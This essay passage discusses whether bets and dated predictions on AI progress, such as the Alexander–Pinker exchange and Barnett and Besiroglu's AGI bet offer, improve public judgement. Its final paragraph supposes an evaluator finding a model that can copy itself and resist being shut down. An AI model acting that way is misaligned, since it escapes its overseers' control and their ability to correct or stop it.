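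His best example comes from 2022. Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and by his account Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 answered the question easily, so Alexander was right. Neither he nor Pinker had bet anything, but they had made opposite predictions that anyone could check.

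Pinker's 2023 remark is harder to grade because the result depends on the measure. He noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". AI has improved exponentially on METR's time horizon, which doubles every few months. But the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which Alexander himself cites as a sort of IQ for AI, has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year. A bet would have forced Pinker and Alexander to choose a measure in 2023.

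Past remarks were even less useful against Pinker's main argument, that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extended from animals to humans to superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Because this argument was not a forecast, Alexander had to answer it with research, including a finding that one common factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores.

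The exchange also has the same weakness as the AI Forecast Ledger, because an opponent picked the quotations. Pinker never agreed that these were his predictions, and a list of Alexander's worst guesses might look bad too. In a bet, both sides agree on the claim before either knows the result.

It seems unlikely to have changed Pinker's mind. Alexander told him that his public writing on AI had been "dishonorable", and that it would be satisfying to watch him squirm while someone read his words back to him. Tetlock's approach requires nearly the opposite, an audience the speaker respects and no pressure to defend old statements. Readers who had not taken a side may have learned more from it than Pinker did.

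### Whether the public judges better

No study has tested the outcome that matters most, which is whether voters, journalists or officials reach better conclusions about AI after seeing a bet or a dated prediction. Amodei's claim that AI would soon write 90% of code is one discouraging example. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, called it "clearly wrong", although he agrees with Amodei on much else. Amodei responded that people had read too much into it. DeBoer complained that the press kept treating Amodei as a prophet months after the deadline, despite his financial stake in being believed.

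One columnist's irritation is weak evidence about the press in general. Journalists also have good reasons to interview the head of a leading AI company whether or not his forecasts come true. An inexpensive experiment could at least partly show whether a missed date matters. A researcher would show one group of readers an executive's new prediction alone and another group the same prediction with his record beside it, then ask both groups how likely they think it is to come true.

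### Objections to betting on AGI

A reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer complained that it contained no arguments and so could not persuade anyone. Barnett answered that he meant it only as a bet. If every bet had to come with an essay, he wrote, people would need many hours for each and would make fewer of them. He is right that a bet can be worthwhile without an essay, but bets can also take the place of arguments. DeBoer presented his offer to Alexander as a substitute for making the same points again. Kurzweil and Kapor avoided this by each publishing an explanation of his position alongside their wager, and a page from each bettor would be enough.

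Betting also draws attention to questions that a score or statistic can settle. Barnett admitted that finding good concrete bets on AI timelines was extremely hard. Kokotajlo and Erdil's other important disagreement was about how AIs that greatly outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and whether the mostly pleasant behaviour of current systems is much of a guide. That would be hard to measure with an official statistic. The usual reply is that a bet on part of a disagreement is better than none, which is true as long as the bettors say what they have left out. Otherwise, onlookers may think that whoever wins a bet on GDP was also right about safety.

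Another complaint is that not everyone can afford to bet. One reader calculated that an opponent who accepted the 2030 version of Barnett and Besiroglu's bet would lock up money for eight years for a 33% return, less than an index fund would be expected to earn. The reader added that offering such bets lets people who expect AGI to take decades look calm and virtuous, while those raising the alarm look desperate. The forum's moderators had also promoted the offer to the front page but not the post it criticised. The football study suggests that bets need not involve much money, since play money did as well as real money there, and bettors can stake $20 or a public retraction. Publicity is harder to do without because an audience often makes the loser pay, but it also attracts people who mainly want attention. Alexander says that podcasters and debating societies besieged him with offers to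 host his debate before Pinker had replied.

Writing the terms of a bet together sometimes makes a debate more cooperative, although some people fear that betting turns an inquiry into a contest. The row between Alexander and Pinker shows that this can happen without a bet. Moll and MacAskill each proposed a clause to protect himself, and each accepted the other's. The person who wrote the fire-alarm post commented under Barnett and Besiroglu's offer that they regretted the post, had retracted it because it was not constructive, and thought the offer a good example of constructive dialogue. This is probably the clearest case of a proposed AGI bet improving someone's conduct. The offer's specific wording impressed the commenter, and nobody had won anything yet.

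The hardest objection to answer is that bets and dated predictions are resolved too late. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, and his essay is titled *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (Irving, 2026). Even a bet on growth may end after governments have made the decisions it was meant to inform.

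Defenders of betting can reply that people don't have to wait for the result, because the odds are available on the day the bettors sign. The growth bet implied a 20% chance of explosive growth by the end of 2033, and a finance ministry could ask in 2026 what it would do differently if that were correct. But those odds only fall somewhere between the views of a handful of people, and a survey or a prediction market would give the ministry a better estimate. Defenders can also suggest betting on early signs of danger. The adversarial collaboration suggests that this would help less than they hope, since even one of the best questions for 2030 was likely to close only a twentieth of the gap.

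Early signs can still be useful if people decide beforehand what they will do about them. One reader asked Barnett and Besiroglu what they would recommend once AI had passed their benchmarks, and pointed out that their offer didn't cover this. Christiano came closer when he wrote down how much an Olympiad gold medal would change his beliefs, but he didn't attach any action to it. Two people who disagree about pausing AI could agree in January 2027 on what each will do at the end of the year. If an outside evaluator has found by then that a model can copy itself and resist being shut down, the sceptic will publicly support a licensing law. If no evaluator has found this after a proper test, the other person will, for a year, stop calling for a pause. They could agree to this without accepting each other's view of 2100, and they would have to act while it could still make a difference.
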